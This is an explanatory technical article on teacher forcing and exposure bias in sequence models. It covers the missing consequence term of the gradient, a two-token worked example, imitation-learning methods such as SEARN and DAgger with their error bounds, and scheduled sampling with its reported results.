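# Teacher forcing, exposure bias and training on a model's own outputs

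## What teacher forcing is and which gradient it leaves out

Teacher forcing is a method of training models that produce sequences, such as language models, which write text one piece at a time. During training, the model predicts each piece from the true text before it, even if it would have written something different. Williams and Zipser (1989) described the method for the small networks of their day in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, and developers still pretrain large language models this way.

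Teacher forcing has two gaps that are easy to confuse. First, it gives the model no practice at continuing its own text, mistakes included, which the model must do when it writes on its own. Second, the model's choices never enter the training text, so training cannot reward a choice for making the rest of the text easier to predict, or penalise it for making the rest harder. Several well-known methods provide the missing practice but leave this credit assignment unchanged.

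### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model works on tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens that the model receives when it predicts the next one are its prefix. From a prefix it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and multiplying these next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

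$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is its prefix, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers (often called weights) that training changes.

The usual measure of prediction error is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms the loss is in bits, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, ½ gives one bit and ¼ gives two. Where the language allows several continuations, no model can bring the average loss down to zero, and the average is lowest when the model gives each token the probability with which it really occurs. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) shows that the per-token losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the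 whole sequence. Minimizing the total loss therefore makes the observed text as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

Every parameter has a slope, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, written $\nabla$, and each training step lowers the loss by moving the parameters a short way against it. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, applies the chain rule backwards from the loss through the calculations that produced it. If it treats a quantity as a constant, the gradient leaves out any effect the parameters have on the loss through that quantity. Most of what follows depends on which quantities are treated as constants.

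### Whose text fills the prefix

Under teacher forcing, every prefix comes from the data. In free-running mode, each token the model produces becomes part of its next prefix. Models generate text in free-running mode because there is no true text to copy from. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) uses "teacher forcing" and maximum-likelihood training as two names for one procedure, and describes the usual arrangement as teacher forcing during training and free-running mode for sampling.

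Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* gives a simple example. The true text begins with "Mary", but the untrained model, given only a start marker, produces "a". If "a" then goes into the prefix, the model is off track and is penalized for every later word. Teacher forcing scores the mistake but replaces "a" with "Mary" in the prefix for the next prediction, so the model is penalized only once for each error.

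The drawback of teacher forcing is that the model trains on prefixes from the data but generates from prefixes of its own output, a mismatch that Ranzato and colleagues named exposure bias.

### The 1989 algorithm and its zeros

Williams and Zipser's definition, which Machine Learning Mastery quotes, describes teacher forcing as a technique already in frequent use. The technique replaces a unit's actual output with the teacher signal, wherever one exists, in the network's subsequent computation. The name appeared in print slightly before their journal article. Pearlmutter's technical report *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, dated 31 December 1988, lists "teacher forcing" in its abstract among the elaborations of its basic idea.

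The 1989 article was mainly about an exact way to compute gradients for recurrent networks while they run. A recurrent network feeds its units' outputs back into itself at the next time step, so that it carries a state forward. Williams and Zipser's algorithm, now known as real-time recurrent learning, needs no fixed training interval, but they acknowledged that it needs a lot of computation and nonlocal communication within the network. It tracks how sensitive each unit's output is to each weight. Willamette University's *Real Time Recurrent Learning*, a set of lecture notes, stresses that this sensitivity includes the weight's effect over the network's whole history, and that the weight need not connect to the unit.

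Write $s^k_{ij}(t)$ for the sensitivity of unit $k$'s output at time $t$ to the weight $w_{ij}$, which leads from unit $j$ to unit $i$. The record updates itself step by step:

$$s^k_{ij}(t+1)=f_k'\big(\mathrm{net}_k(t)\big)\Big[\sum_{l}w_{kl}\,s^l_{ij}(t)+\delta_{ik}\,z_j(t)\Big]$$

The factor in front is the slope of unit $k$'s response to its total input. The sum collects the weight's indirect effects, which reach unit $k$ through the other units that the weight affected one step earlier. The last term is the weight's direct effect, where $z_j(t)$ is the value that arrives along the weight. This term is present only when the weight belongs to unit $k$ ($\delta_{ik}$ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise).

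When the teacher forces unit $l$ at time $t$, the unit passes on a number from the data. No weight can change that number, so its derivative with respect to every weight is zero, and the unit's contribution drops out of the sum. The zero is exact, because the unit's own output does not affect later steps. As Pearlmutter (1990) points out in the survey *Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks*, the unit still learns from its own error, because the method measures errors before it forces the outputs.

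The same zero appears in Pearlmutter's version of the method for continuous-time networks, which have no discrete steps at which to replace the output. He added a control signal that holds each output unit at its target, and defined the error as the amount of control required. A small change to a forced unit then has no effect, because the control cancels it immediately. Early reports on whether forcing helped are mixed. According to Pearlmutter, Williams and Zipser reported a radical cut in training time, while others who tried the method on networks with more hidden units had difficulties.

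### Why a transformer can train on every position at once

A different kind of speed probably did more to keep teacher forcing in use. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes a list of numbers from the layer below, using that position's own numbers and, through a mechanism called attention, the numbers at earlier positions. A mask blocks attention to later positions, so no prediction can be computed from its own answer.

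Nothing in this computation has to wait for a predicted token, provided that all the tokens are known beforehand. Under teacher forcing they are, because they come from the data. The hardware can therefore compute the first layer for every position together, then the second layer for every position, and so on to the top. A text of a thousand tokens yields its thousand predictions in a single pass. Generating a thousand tokens takes a thousand steps in order, since each prefix contains a token that did not exist until the previous step finished. (An ordinary recurrent network gains much less. Even with true tokens at every input, it must compute its states one after another.)

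PixelRNN, a model that produces images pixel by pixel, runs in parallel under teacher forcing but not when it samples. Lamb and colleagues warned that training it with a method that needs samples would therefore be very slow. Any method that trains a model on its own text has the same problem.

*Towards End-to-end Handwritten Document Recognition* (2022) lists parallel computation as one advantage of teacher forcing. Another is that the model gets correct prefixes early in training, when its own predictions are too poor for it to learn much from them. The paper advises against using teacher forcing all the time, because a model that has only seen perfect context copes badly with errors. It suggests switching to the model's own predictions after the first epochs (passes through the training data).

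### The gradient of a loss on sampled text

To see what that switch could change, suppose that the model samples a whole sequence $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and that something scores its prediction at every position along the way. Let $\ell_t$ be the cross-entropy at position $t$ against the correct distribution for the prefix that the model actually produced. (Real data seldom supply correct answers for arbitrary prefixes. The assumption keeps the algebra clean.) The expected total loss is

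$$J(\theta)=\sum_{x}p_\theta(x)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta,x_{<t})$$

The parameters occur in two places. They decide how well the model predicts from a given prefix, through $\ell_t$, and they decide how often each prefix comes up at all, through $p_\theta(x)$. The product rule gives one term for each. For the second, replace $\nabla p_\theta(x)$ with $p_\theta(x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(x)$, which is the same quantity, and use the fact that the logarithm of a product is a sum over tokens:

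$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\ell_t\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\sum_{s}\ell_s\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sequences that the model samples.

The inner sum over $s$ runs over all positions, but much of it cancels. A loss at position $t$ or earlier depends only on tokens before $x_t$, so the choice of $x_t$ cannot affect it. Multiplying $\nabla\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ by a quantity that does not depend on $x_t$ gives zero on average, because the probabilities of all possible tokens always add up to 1 and the slope of a constant is zero. Only the losses after $t$ survive:

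$$\nabla J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\ell_t\Big]}_{\text{direct term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\sum_{s>t}\ell_s\Big]}_{\text{consequence term}}$$

The direct term improves each prediction given its prefix. The consequence term lowers the probability of tokens that tend to lead to high later loss and raises the probability of those that tend to lead to low later loss. The signs flip if a reward replaces the loss, and the sum starts at $t$ instead of $t+1$ if the score depends on the sampled token itself.

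Teacher forcing replaces $p_\theta(x)$ in the formula for $J$ with the distribution of the data. That distribution doesn't depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero and the consequence term disappears. Teacher forcing therefore computes the full gradient of its own loss, because under this loss a prediction doesn't affect later inputs.

Other methods put the model's own tokens into the prefix but discard the consequence term, even though it is non-zero. This often happens by default. Ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through a sampled token because sampling is a discrete choice, so software that feeds the token back treats it as a constant unless someone adds the consequence term by hand. The effect is the same as that of a stop-gradient, an explicit instruction to treat a quantity as constant. Ranzato and colleagues describe a method of this type, Data as Demonstrator, which mixes model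 predictions into the prefixes and sends no gradient back through them.

Training is consequence-blind if it gives a prediction no credit for its effect on later inputs. Teacher forcing is consequence-blind because predictions have no effect on later inputs, and a stop-gradient method is consequence-blind because the gradient computation leaves that effect out. "Myopic" is the more common term, but writers also use it for other properties. On-policy training uses sequences sampled from the model being trained. It can still be consequence-blind, because the direct term in the formula averages over the model's own text even without the consequence term.

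### The path that stays open

A later loss still influences what the model computes at earlier tokens, through the $\nabla\ell_t$ in the direct term. The prediction at position $t$ depends both on the tokens in the prefix and on the internal numbers that the model computed at earlier positions. A transformer uses these numbers through attention, and a recurrent network carries them forward in its hidden state. Backpropagation from $\ell_t$ follows these connections backward, along what is called the hidden-state path, and adjusts the computation at earlier positions to improve the later prediction.

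Teacher forcing replaces only the model's tokens, not its hidden states, so gradients in a language model can still flow back through the hidden states to earlier positions. The loss at the fiftieth token can therefore train the model to compute something useful at the tenth, but it can't make the model more likely to choose a tenth token that would lead to a better fiftieth.

Whether the path survives depends on what the teacher overwrites. In a Jordan network, an older and simpler design, the only recurrent connections run from the outputs back to the inputs. When the teacher forces those outputs, Pearlmutter observed, "no real recurrent paths remain", and training needs to look back only a single time step. But anything such a network has to remember must be visible in its desired outputs. Pearlmutter gave drawing a figure eight as an impossible task, because the pen passes through the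 crossing point in two directions and its position alone doesn't determine where to go next.

Researchers who model physical systems often force the network's state itself. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) analyzes the case where this happens only at chosen times. At such a time $t$, the derivative of the next state $z_{t+1}$ with respect to $z_t$ is zero, so forcing blocks the gradient through the hidden state as well. The loss at $t+1$ therefore trains only the last step of computation, and nothing before the forcing.

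Forcing can also be partial. Sagtekin (2025), in *Error Forcing Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the general form, in which the forced state is $(1-\alpha)$ times the network's own state plus $\alpha$ times the teacher's. With $\alpha=0$ there is no forcing. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the derivative through the blend is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ at every forced step, so the influence of distant losses fades without vanishing. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) still trains with a version of this, but blends only the part of the state that the observations determine. Gradient can therefore flow through the rest of the state even when $\alpha=1$. This is similar to a language model, where the tokens are forced but the hidden states are not.

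### A two-token language

The consequence term is easy to calculate for a very small language in which every text has two tokens. The first token is *a* or *b*, with equal probability. The second is always *c* after *a*, and is *d* or *e* with equal probability after *b*.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to *a* as the first token. Under teacher forcing, the average loss on the first token is lowest at $p=0.5$, where it is one bit. A perfect model's loss on the second token is zero after *a* and one bit after *b*. Each of these prefixes appears in half of the data, so its average loss on the second token is half a bit. The lowest average total loss that any model can reach on this language is therefore 1.5 bits.

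Next, change one thing. The model samples its own first token, and that token becomes the prefix for the second prediction. The label for the second token is correct for whatever prefix the model produced: *c* after *a*, and *d* or *e* at even odds after *b*. The first prediction still takes its score from the data. If the model has learned the second step perfectly, its total loss in bits is

$$L(p)=-\tfrac12\log_2 p-\tfrac12\log_2(1-p)+(1-p)$$

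The last term is new. The model now pays the extra bit only as often as it chooses *b* itself.

At $p=0.5$ the direct term is zero, since the first prediction is already as good as it can be. For the consequence term, take the two samples in turn. If the model draws *a*, the later loss is 0 and contributes nothing. If it draws *b*, the later loss is 1, and the slope of $\log(1-p)$ at that point is $-2$. Each happens half the time, so the average is $-1$: the total loss falls by about a hundredth of a bit for every hundredth added to $p$. Training with the full gradient therefore raises $p$, and stops where

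$$\frac{2p-1}{p(1-p)}=2\ln 2$$

which gives $p\approx0.66$ and a loss of about 1.42 bits.

| Loss in bits | $p=0.5$ | $p\approx0.66$ |
|---|---|---|
| First token, scored against the data | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Second token, after the model's own first token | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Total | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| Total for the same model on text from the data | 1.50 | 1.57 |

The model with the lower training loss is the worse model of the language. It overstates how often *a* occurs, which adds 0.07 bits to its loss on the first token, but lowers its later loss by 0.16 bits because prediction is easier after *a*. Only the scoring of the first token against the data limits this drift. Without it, the model could reach zero loss by producing *a* every time. The drift also grows with the difference in later loss. If the later loss were ten bits higher after *b* than after *a*, the optimal probability of *a* would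 be about 0.93, and in texts of ordinary length two openings could easily differ by that much.

Adding a stop-gradient at the sampled token removes the drift. The model still samples its first token and receives it as its prefix, so it still trains on its own text. The update to $p$ now contains only the direct term, so $p$ settles at 0.5, as it does under teacher forcing. Raising $p$ further would still lower the total loss, but the stop-gradient excludes that effect from the update.

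In this toy example, the stop-gradient version and teacher forcing produce identical models because the toy model can learn every prefix perfectly. The two methods differ more with a real model, which has limited capacity. If it trains on its own prefixes, it will use more of that capacity for the prefixes it tends to produce. That can make it better at continuing its own text, but it doesn't train the model to produce text that is easier to continue.

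### Four questions for any training method

Methods that depart from teacher forcing change different parts of this arrangement, often several at once. It is hard to tell which parts from the methods' names, but the answers to four questions distinguish them.

1. Whose prefix does the model train on? Under teacher forcing it is always the data's. In other methods it may be the model's own, a mixture of the two, or text from a different model.
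2. What is the target at that prefix? Under teacher forcing it is the token that followed in the data, which fits the prefix because both come from the same text. Once the prefix is the model's own, a suitable target has to come from somewhere else.
3. Does later loss credit earlier token choices? Under teacher forcing it does not. This is the question of whether the consequence term is present, and it moved the optimum in the two-token language from 0.5 to 0.66.
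4. Does later loss reach earlier hidden states? In a teacher-forced language model it does, through attention or recurrence.

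## Compounding error in imitation learning, 2009 to 2011

Several years before exposure bias had a name, researchers who trained programs to drive and play games were working on the same problem. Their field is imitation learning, in which a program learns to make decisions by copying an expert. The simplest method, behavior cloning, records the situations (called states) that the expert met and the action the expert took in each. It then trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, to predict the expert's action from the state. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) that training a language model on next tokens is a special case of behavior cloning. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the data.

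A program that learns to drive by copying a good driver trains mostly on examples of a car in the middle of the road. If it steers slightly wrong and drifts toward the edge, it reaches states for which it has no examples, so it is more likely to steer wrong again. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) uses the field's term, covariate shift, for this difference between the states the expert visits in the training data and the states the learner reaches in use.

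### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's states, and that a run has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The chance that the policy leaves the expert's path at some point in the run is then at most $T\epsilon$. The training error gives no information about what happens after that, so in the worst case every remaining step incurs the full cost, which adds up to at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

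$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run.

With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the policy leaves the path in at most one run in ten, and each such run adds a cost of at most 100, so the expected extra cost is at most 10. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, a hundred steps would contain 0.1 mistakes on average. Doubling $T$ to 200 raises the bound on the expected extra cost to 40 and the average number of mistakes to 0.2.

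The quadratic figure is a worst case, and reaching it takes bad luck of a particular kind: all the error falls on the first step, and a wrong first step ruins the whole run. If the errors are spread evenly and the first one still ruins everything after it, the expected cost is about 4.9. A less extreme case comes from Matti Kääriäinen, who considered sequences of two-valued labels. His formula for the expected number of mistakes is

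$$\frac T2-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12$$

This formula applies when a wrong label makes the next ones wrong too, until a second error flips them back. It gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same $\epsilon$ and $T$. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) shortens the formula to $T/2$, which is accurate only when $T$ is much larger than $1/\epsilon$. The quadratic bound is also useless beyond 1,000 steps at this error rate, because $T^2\epsilon$ then exceeds $T$, the largest number of mistakes possible in a run.

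### SEARN

Daumé and colleagues worked on tasks such as labeling each word in a sentence with its part of speech. A common kind of model used its previous labels to predict the next one, but trained on correct previous labels, which is teacher forcing under another name. Their algorithm, SEARN, trains on the model's own labels instead:

1. Start with a policy that can look up the correct answers in the training data.
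2. Run the current policy on each training example and record the states it passes through.
3. In each state, try every possible action. After each action, run the current policy to the end of the sequence and compute the loss of the complete output. The action's cost is the difference between this loss and the loss after the best action.
4. Train a classifier to choose actions with low cost.
5. Form a new policy that uses the new classifier with probability $\beta$ at each decision and the old policy otherwise. Go back to step 2, and stop when the policy hardly depends on the looked-up answers.

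SEARN combines policies rather than pooling its data from round to round. Its labels already include the consequences of each action, because step 3 scores each action by how the whole sequence turns out. If the loss in the two-token language counts only the second token, choosing *a* gives a loss of 0 and choosing *b* gives a loss of one bit, so the classifier learns to choose *a*.

The guarantee for SEARN bounds the final policy's loss by the initial policy's loss, plus $2T\ln T$ times the average loss of the learned classifiers, plus a remainder that shrinks as $T$ grows. The bound therefore grows nearly linearly in $T$. But the proof sets $\beta=1/T^3$ and runs $2T^3\ln T$ rounds, or about 9 million for $T=100$. Daumé and colleagues call these values pessimistic and choose $\beta$ on held-out data instead.

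Step 3 takes a lot of computation when there are many possible actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single text of 1,000 tokens would need 50 million continuations per round. A faster version computes each action's loss as though the initial policy finished the sequence, and Daumé and colleagues found that it worked about as well on easy problems.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a simpler algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which appeared at a conference in 2011. DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions during training.

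In the first round the expert acts, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions. In the second round the learner acts, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached. The algorithm adds these pairs to the dataset and trains a new policy on all of it. Each later round repeats this with the latest policy. The expert may also take some of the actions in the early rounds, when the learner's choices would lead to many irrelevant states. At the end, the algorithm returns the policy that did best in validation.

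Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Behavior cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovery. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its data contained no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger collected examples from those states.

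The third test, reading handwritten words, is closer to language. The program reads one letter at a time and uses its previous guess to help with the next. It got 82% of letters right when it ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. DAgger helped much less here than in the games, perhaps because the previous guess is only a small part of the input and the image still shows the right letter.

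The first part of DAgger's guarantee bounds the policy's error in the states it reaches itself. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss, over all the states visited in $N$ rounds, of the single policy that fits them best. Suppose the loss is bounded and strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with a single minimum), the expert's share of the actions shrinks fast enough, and each round has unlimited samples. Then roughly $T$ rounds are enough for some policy in the series to have loss at most $\epsilon_N+O(1/T)$ in its own states. With only a few runs per round, the proof needs on the order of $T^2$ rounds.

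The second part turns this error into a cost. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Then for some policy in the series

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

provided that the loss is never smaller than the rate of disagreement with the expert. (When $u$ is large, the number of rounds must grow with it.) If cost just counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1, and with $\epsilon_N=0.001$ and $T=100$ the main term is 0.1. If a single mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

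The comparison between 10 and 0.1 also assumes the error rate is the same in both cases. The $\epsilon$ of behavior cloning covers only the expert's states, but $\epsilon_N$ includes all the strange states the learner reached. A simple policy may be unable to fit them all, in which case $\epsilon_N$ is larger and more rounds can't fix that.

### DAgger in the two-token language

What DAgger ultimately wants is a policy with low loss in the states it reaches:

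$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

Here $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states that policy $\pi$ reaches, and $\ell(s,\pi)$ is its loss against the expert in state $s$. The policy appears in both the distribution and the loss, as the model's parameters did in the loss on sampled text. DAgger, however, trains its next policy $\pi$ on states that earlier policies $\pi_i$ have already visited, so each round contributes $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$. Those states are fixed while $\pi$ is trained, so changing $\pi$ affects only the loss in them.

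In the two-token language, suppose that the model from round $i$ starts with *a* with probability $p_i$, and that an expert supplies the correct distribution at each step. The loss for a new model that has learned the second step perfectly is

$$-\tfrac12\log_2p-\tfrac12\log_2(1-p)+(1-p_i)$$

The earlier version of this formula ended in $(1-p)$, which moved the minimum to $p=0.66$. Here the last term is constant, so the minimum is at $p=0.5$, as under teacher forcing. DAgger changes the prefixes but omits the consequence term.

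Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, confirm that interactive methods of this kind neither need nor benefit from information about the cost of actions, and propose a method that uses it. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes DAgger as a reduction to supervised learning with interaction. The interaction supplies new states, but each round of training is ordinary supervised learning.

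Two things partly offset this. An expert who plans ahead chooses actions for their consequences, so a learner that copies those actions gets some of the benefit of planning without doing any. The final policy is also chosen by comparing the candidates on the states each one reaches, which favors policies that avoid difficult states. This selection step is not essential, though, because the same guarantee holds for a policy picked at random from the series.

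### Why text had no expert to ask

The handwriting task requires no extra labelling by an expert, because the right answer for an image of an "r" is "r" whatever the program guessed for the previous letter. A human driver can say how to steer from almost any position on the track, and the Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state.

Ordinary text offers nothing like this. If the data contain "Mary had a little lamb" and the model writes "Mary went", the data contain the word that followed "Mary had", but not the word that should follow "Mary went" in this text. Using the third word of the original would give "Mary went a", which is wrong, although scheduled sampling, a method from 2015, uses such targets. A person could suggest "home" or "to", but training would need an answer for every prefix the model produced, with new answers in every round, and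 one word gives much less information than the probabilities of all the reasonable continuations. Large language models now supply such probabilities for the text of smaller models, but in 2011 no model was good enough to do so.

SEARN has the same difficulty, because it needs a loss function that can score any complete output. Labeling tasks have one, but in open-ended writing, comparing a text with a quite different reference doesn't show how good the text is.

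### When length does not matter

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given, and so leaves open how small training makes that rate. Foster, Block and Misra answered this in 2024 for training with the log-loss, the cross-entropy loss of language models. As Rohatgi and colleagues restate the result, suppose that training chooses from a set $\Pi$ of models the one that gives the highest total probability to $n$ independent texts, and that $\Pi$ contains the true distribution $p^*$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen model $\hat p$ satisfies

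$$D_H^2(\hat p,p^*)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of $\big(\sqrt{\hat p(x)}-\sqrt{p^*(x)}\big)^2$ over all complete texts $x$. It is zero when the model generates each text exactly as often as it really occurs. If a quality measure scores each text between 0 and 1, the model's texts score on average at most $D_H$ below real ones.

The bound does not depend on the length of the texts. With a million candidate models, 100,000 training texts and $\delta=0.01$, the drop in quality is at most about 0.02, whether the texts have ten tokens or ten thousand. Length doesn't matter because the per-token losses add up to the loss on the whole text. Teacher forcing therefore fits the distribution of complete texts, even though it never samples a text from the model.

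This result requires the set of models to contain the true distribution and the optimizer to find the best model in it. The set must not grow with the length of the text, which is plausible if the same parameters serve every position, as in a transformer. The quality score must also stay between 0 and 1 at every length. If each of $T$ steps can instead have a cost of up to 1, as in the 2010 setting, the bound on the total cost is $T$ times larger and grows linearly, so the two results don't conflict.

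### When no model in the set is right

The first condition is the doubtful one, since no model of limited size represents all the text on the internet exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues study this case, called misspecification. They ask how much worse the trained model is than the best one available:

$$D_H^2(\hat p,p^*)\le C\cdot\min_{p\in\Pi}D_H^2(p,p^*)+\text{sampling error}$$

For teacher forcing with the log-loss, they show that $C$ can grow linearly with $T$ even with unlimited data. The growth is at most linear if the true probability of a token never exceeds some fixed multiple of the probability the models give it.

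An example with only two models shows how this can happen. The first is perfect except on one prompt in a thousand, where it gives each correct token a probability of ½. The second is perfect except at the first token of every text, where it gives the correct token a probability of 0.55. When generating text, the second model therefore goes wrong in 45% of its texts, and the first in at most 0.1%. With texts of 100 tokens, the first model's average loss is 0.1 bits per text and the second's is 0.86, so teacher forcing selects the first. With texts of 1,000 tokens, the first model's loss rises to 1 bit and the second's is unchanged, so teacher forcing selects the second. The first model's rare failure adds one bit of loss at every token of the affected texts, even though those texts have usually gone wrong within the first few tokens.

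Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that minimizes a sum of per-token losses has a $C$ at least proportional to $T$ in some cases. This includes some methods that train on the learner's own states, such as forward training, which trains a separate policy for each step on the states that the earlier policies produce. Training on a model's own prefixes is therefore not enough by itself to avoid the problem. But the proof has two limitations. It uses models with separate parameters for each position, and the best of these models has a squared distance of only $2^{-T}$ from the truth, so even $T$ times that amount is negligible for long texts. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation and leave open whether other interactive methods can do better.

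The training data do contain enough information to avoid the problem. The $\rho$-estimator compares the probabilities that rival models assign to whole texts, and it keeps $C$ constant regardless of text length. But it has to test each candidate against every rival, which is impractical for large sets of models. For a simple class of language models with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant $C$, if a standard assumption from cryptography holds. Their proof does not rule out an efficient method for a learner that has access to the expert's probabilities as well as its choices, as a small model can when it learns from a larger one.

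## Scheduled sampling and why its objective is inconsistent, 2015

DAgger needs an expert, which ordinary text doesn't provide. In 2015, two groups of researchers used the training data instead. They trained the model to predict the next item in the recorded sequence, whatever it had produced so far.

*Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) introduced Data as Demonstrator, a method that trains a model of numerical series on its own predictions. The method first trains the model to predict each state of a system from the previous one. It then runs the model from the start of each recorded series, pairs each predicted state with the recorded state one step later, adds these pairs to the dataset and trains the model again.

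In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues tested the method on a toy slot car whose track position runs from 0 to 1. On one recording, ordinary training gave a linear model that multiplied errors in one direction by 1.0122 at every step, which makes them 38 times larger after 300 steps. Data as Demonstrator lowered the factor to 0.9986, and the error over 300 steps fell from 0.54 to 0.03. On a second recording, the ordinary model was already stable and the gain was small.

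The recorded targets make sense here because they can still correct a small error. If the simulated car is slightly ahead of the real one, the real car's next position is a reasonable target and pulls the simulation back. Venkatraman and colleagues warned that this can fail when a predicted state coincides with a state from elsewhere in the data. The same input then has conflicting targets, as happens constantly in text.

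### A coin flip for every token

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the same principle to language. Their method, scheduled sampling, goes through each training sequence token by token:

1. The model predicts the next token from the current prefix, and its loss is the cross-entropy against the token in the data.
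2. A coin flip decides what enters the prefix. With probability $\epsilon$ it is the true token. Otherwise it is the model's own, either a sample from the predicted probabilities or the most likely token.
3. The model predicts the following token from this prefix. The target again comes from the data, even if the prefix no longer matches it.

With $\epsilon=1$ this is teacher forcing, and with $\epsilon=0$ every token in the prefix is the model's own. An untrained model produces nearly random tokens, so $\epsilon$ starts high and falls as training proceeds. Bengio and colleagues proposed three schedules, where $i$ counts the training steps and $k$ and $c$ set the speed:

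- linear decay, $\epsilon_i=\max(\epsilon_{\min},\,k-ci)$
- exponential decay, $\epsilon_i=k^i$ with $k<1$
- inverse sigmoid decay, $\epsilon_i=k/(k+e^{i/k})$ with $k\ge1$

Inverse sigmoid decay starts slowly. With $k=1000$, $\epsilon$ is still 0.87 after 5,000 steps, then falls to 0.5 at about 6,900 and 0.04 by 10,000. Flipping the coin once for a whole sequence worked much worse than flipping it for every token, probably because long runs of the model's own errors built up early in training.

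Scheduled sampling as published trains a model on prefixes that include its own choices, but doesn't teach it which choices turn out well. Bengio and colleagues noted that the gradient of later losses could pass back through the sampled token, but they left this for future work. In their speech experiments, the models that trained on samples performed best after about 9 epochs and then got worse, while the baseline improved until about epoch 14. They suspected this was because the training ignored the gradient of the sampling probabilities.

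### Captions, parse trees and speech

Bengio and colleagues compared scheduled sampling with teacher forcing and with "always sampling", which keeps $\epsilon$ at 0 from the start. All the models were recurrent networks.

| | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | Always sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, BLEU-4 (higher is better) | 28.8 | 30.6 | 11.2 |
| Parsing, F1 (higher is better) | 86.54 | 88.08 | no usable score |
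| Speech, next-step error in % | 15.0 | 34.3 | 34.6 |
| Speech, decoding error in % | 46.0 | 34.5 | 35.8 |

The captioning models were trained on 75,000 images with five human captions each and were scored on 5,000 others. BLEU-4 measures how many word sequences, up to four words long, a text shares with the reference texts. One control tested whether any noise in the prefix would help as much as the model's own samples by replacing them with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. It scored 29.2 on BLEU-4, so noise accounts for less than a quarter of the gain on this metric. Noise accounts for more than half of the gain on CIDEr, another overlap metric, where teacher forcing scored 89.5, random tokens 90.9 and scheduled sampling 92.1.

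In the parsing task, the model writes a sentence's grammatical structure as a string of symbols, and F1 combines the share of its output that is correct with the share of the correct structure it found. With only 40,000 training sentences, overfitting was a serious problem, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether scheduled sampling helped by reducing overfitting or by reducing the mismatch between training and use. Scheduled sampling did add to the benefit of dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. F1 was 87.0 with dropout alone and 88.68 with both.

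In the speech experiment, the task was to label each short frame of a recording with the speech sound it belongs to. Scheduled sampling more than doubled next-step error, which was measured on the validation set with the model given the true previous label. But it cut decoding error by a quarter, measured on the test set with the model given only its own previous label. Bengio and colleagues' explanation is that the same label usually lasts for several frames, so a teacher-forced model can do very well by relying on the previous label and neglecting the audio. When the previous label is the model's own guess, relying on it preserves mistakes.

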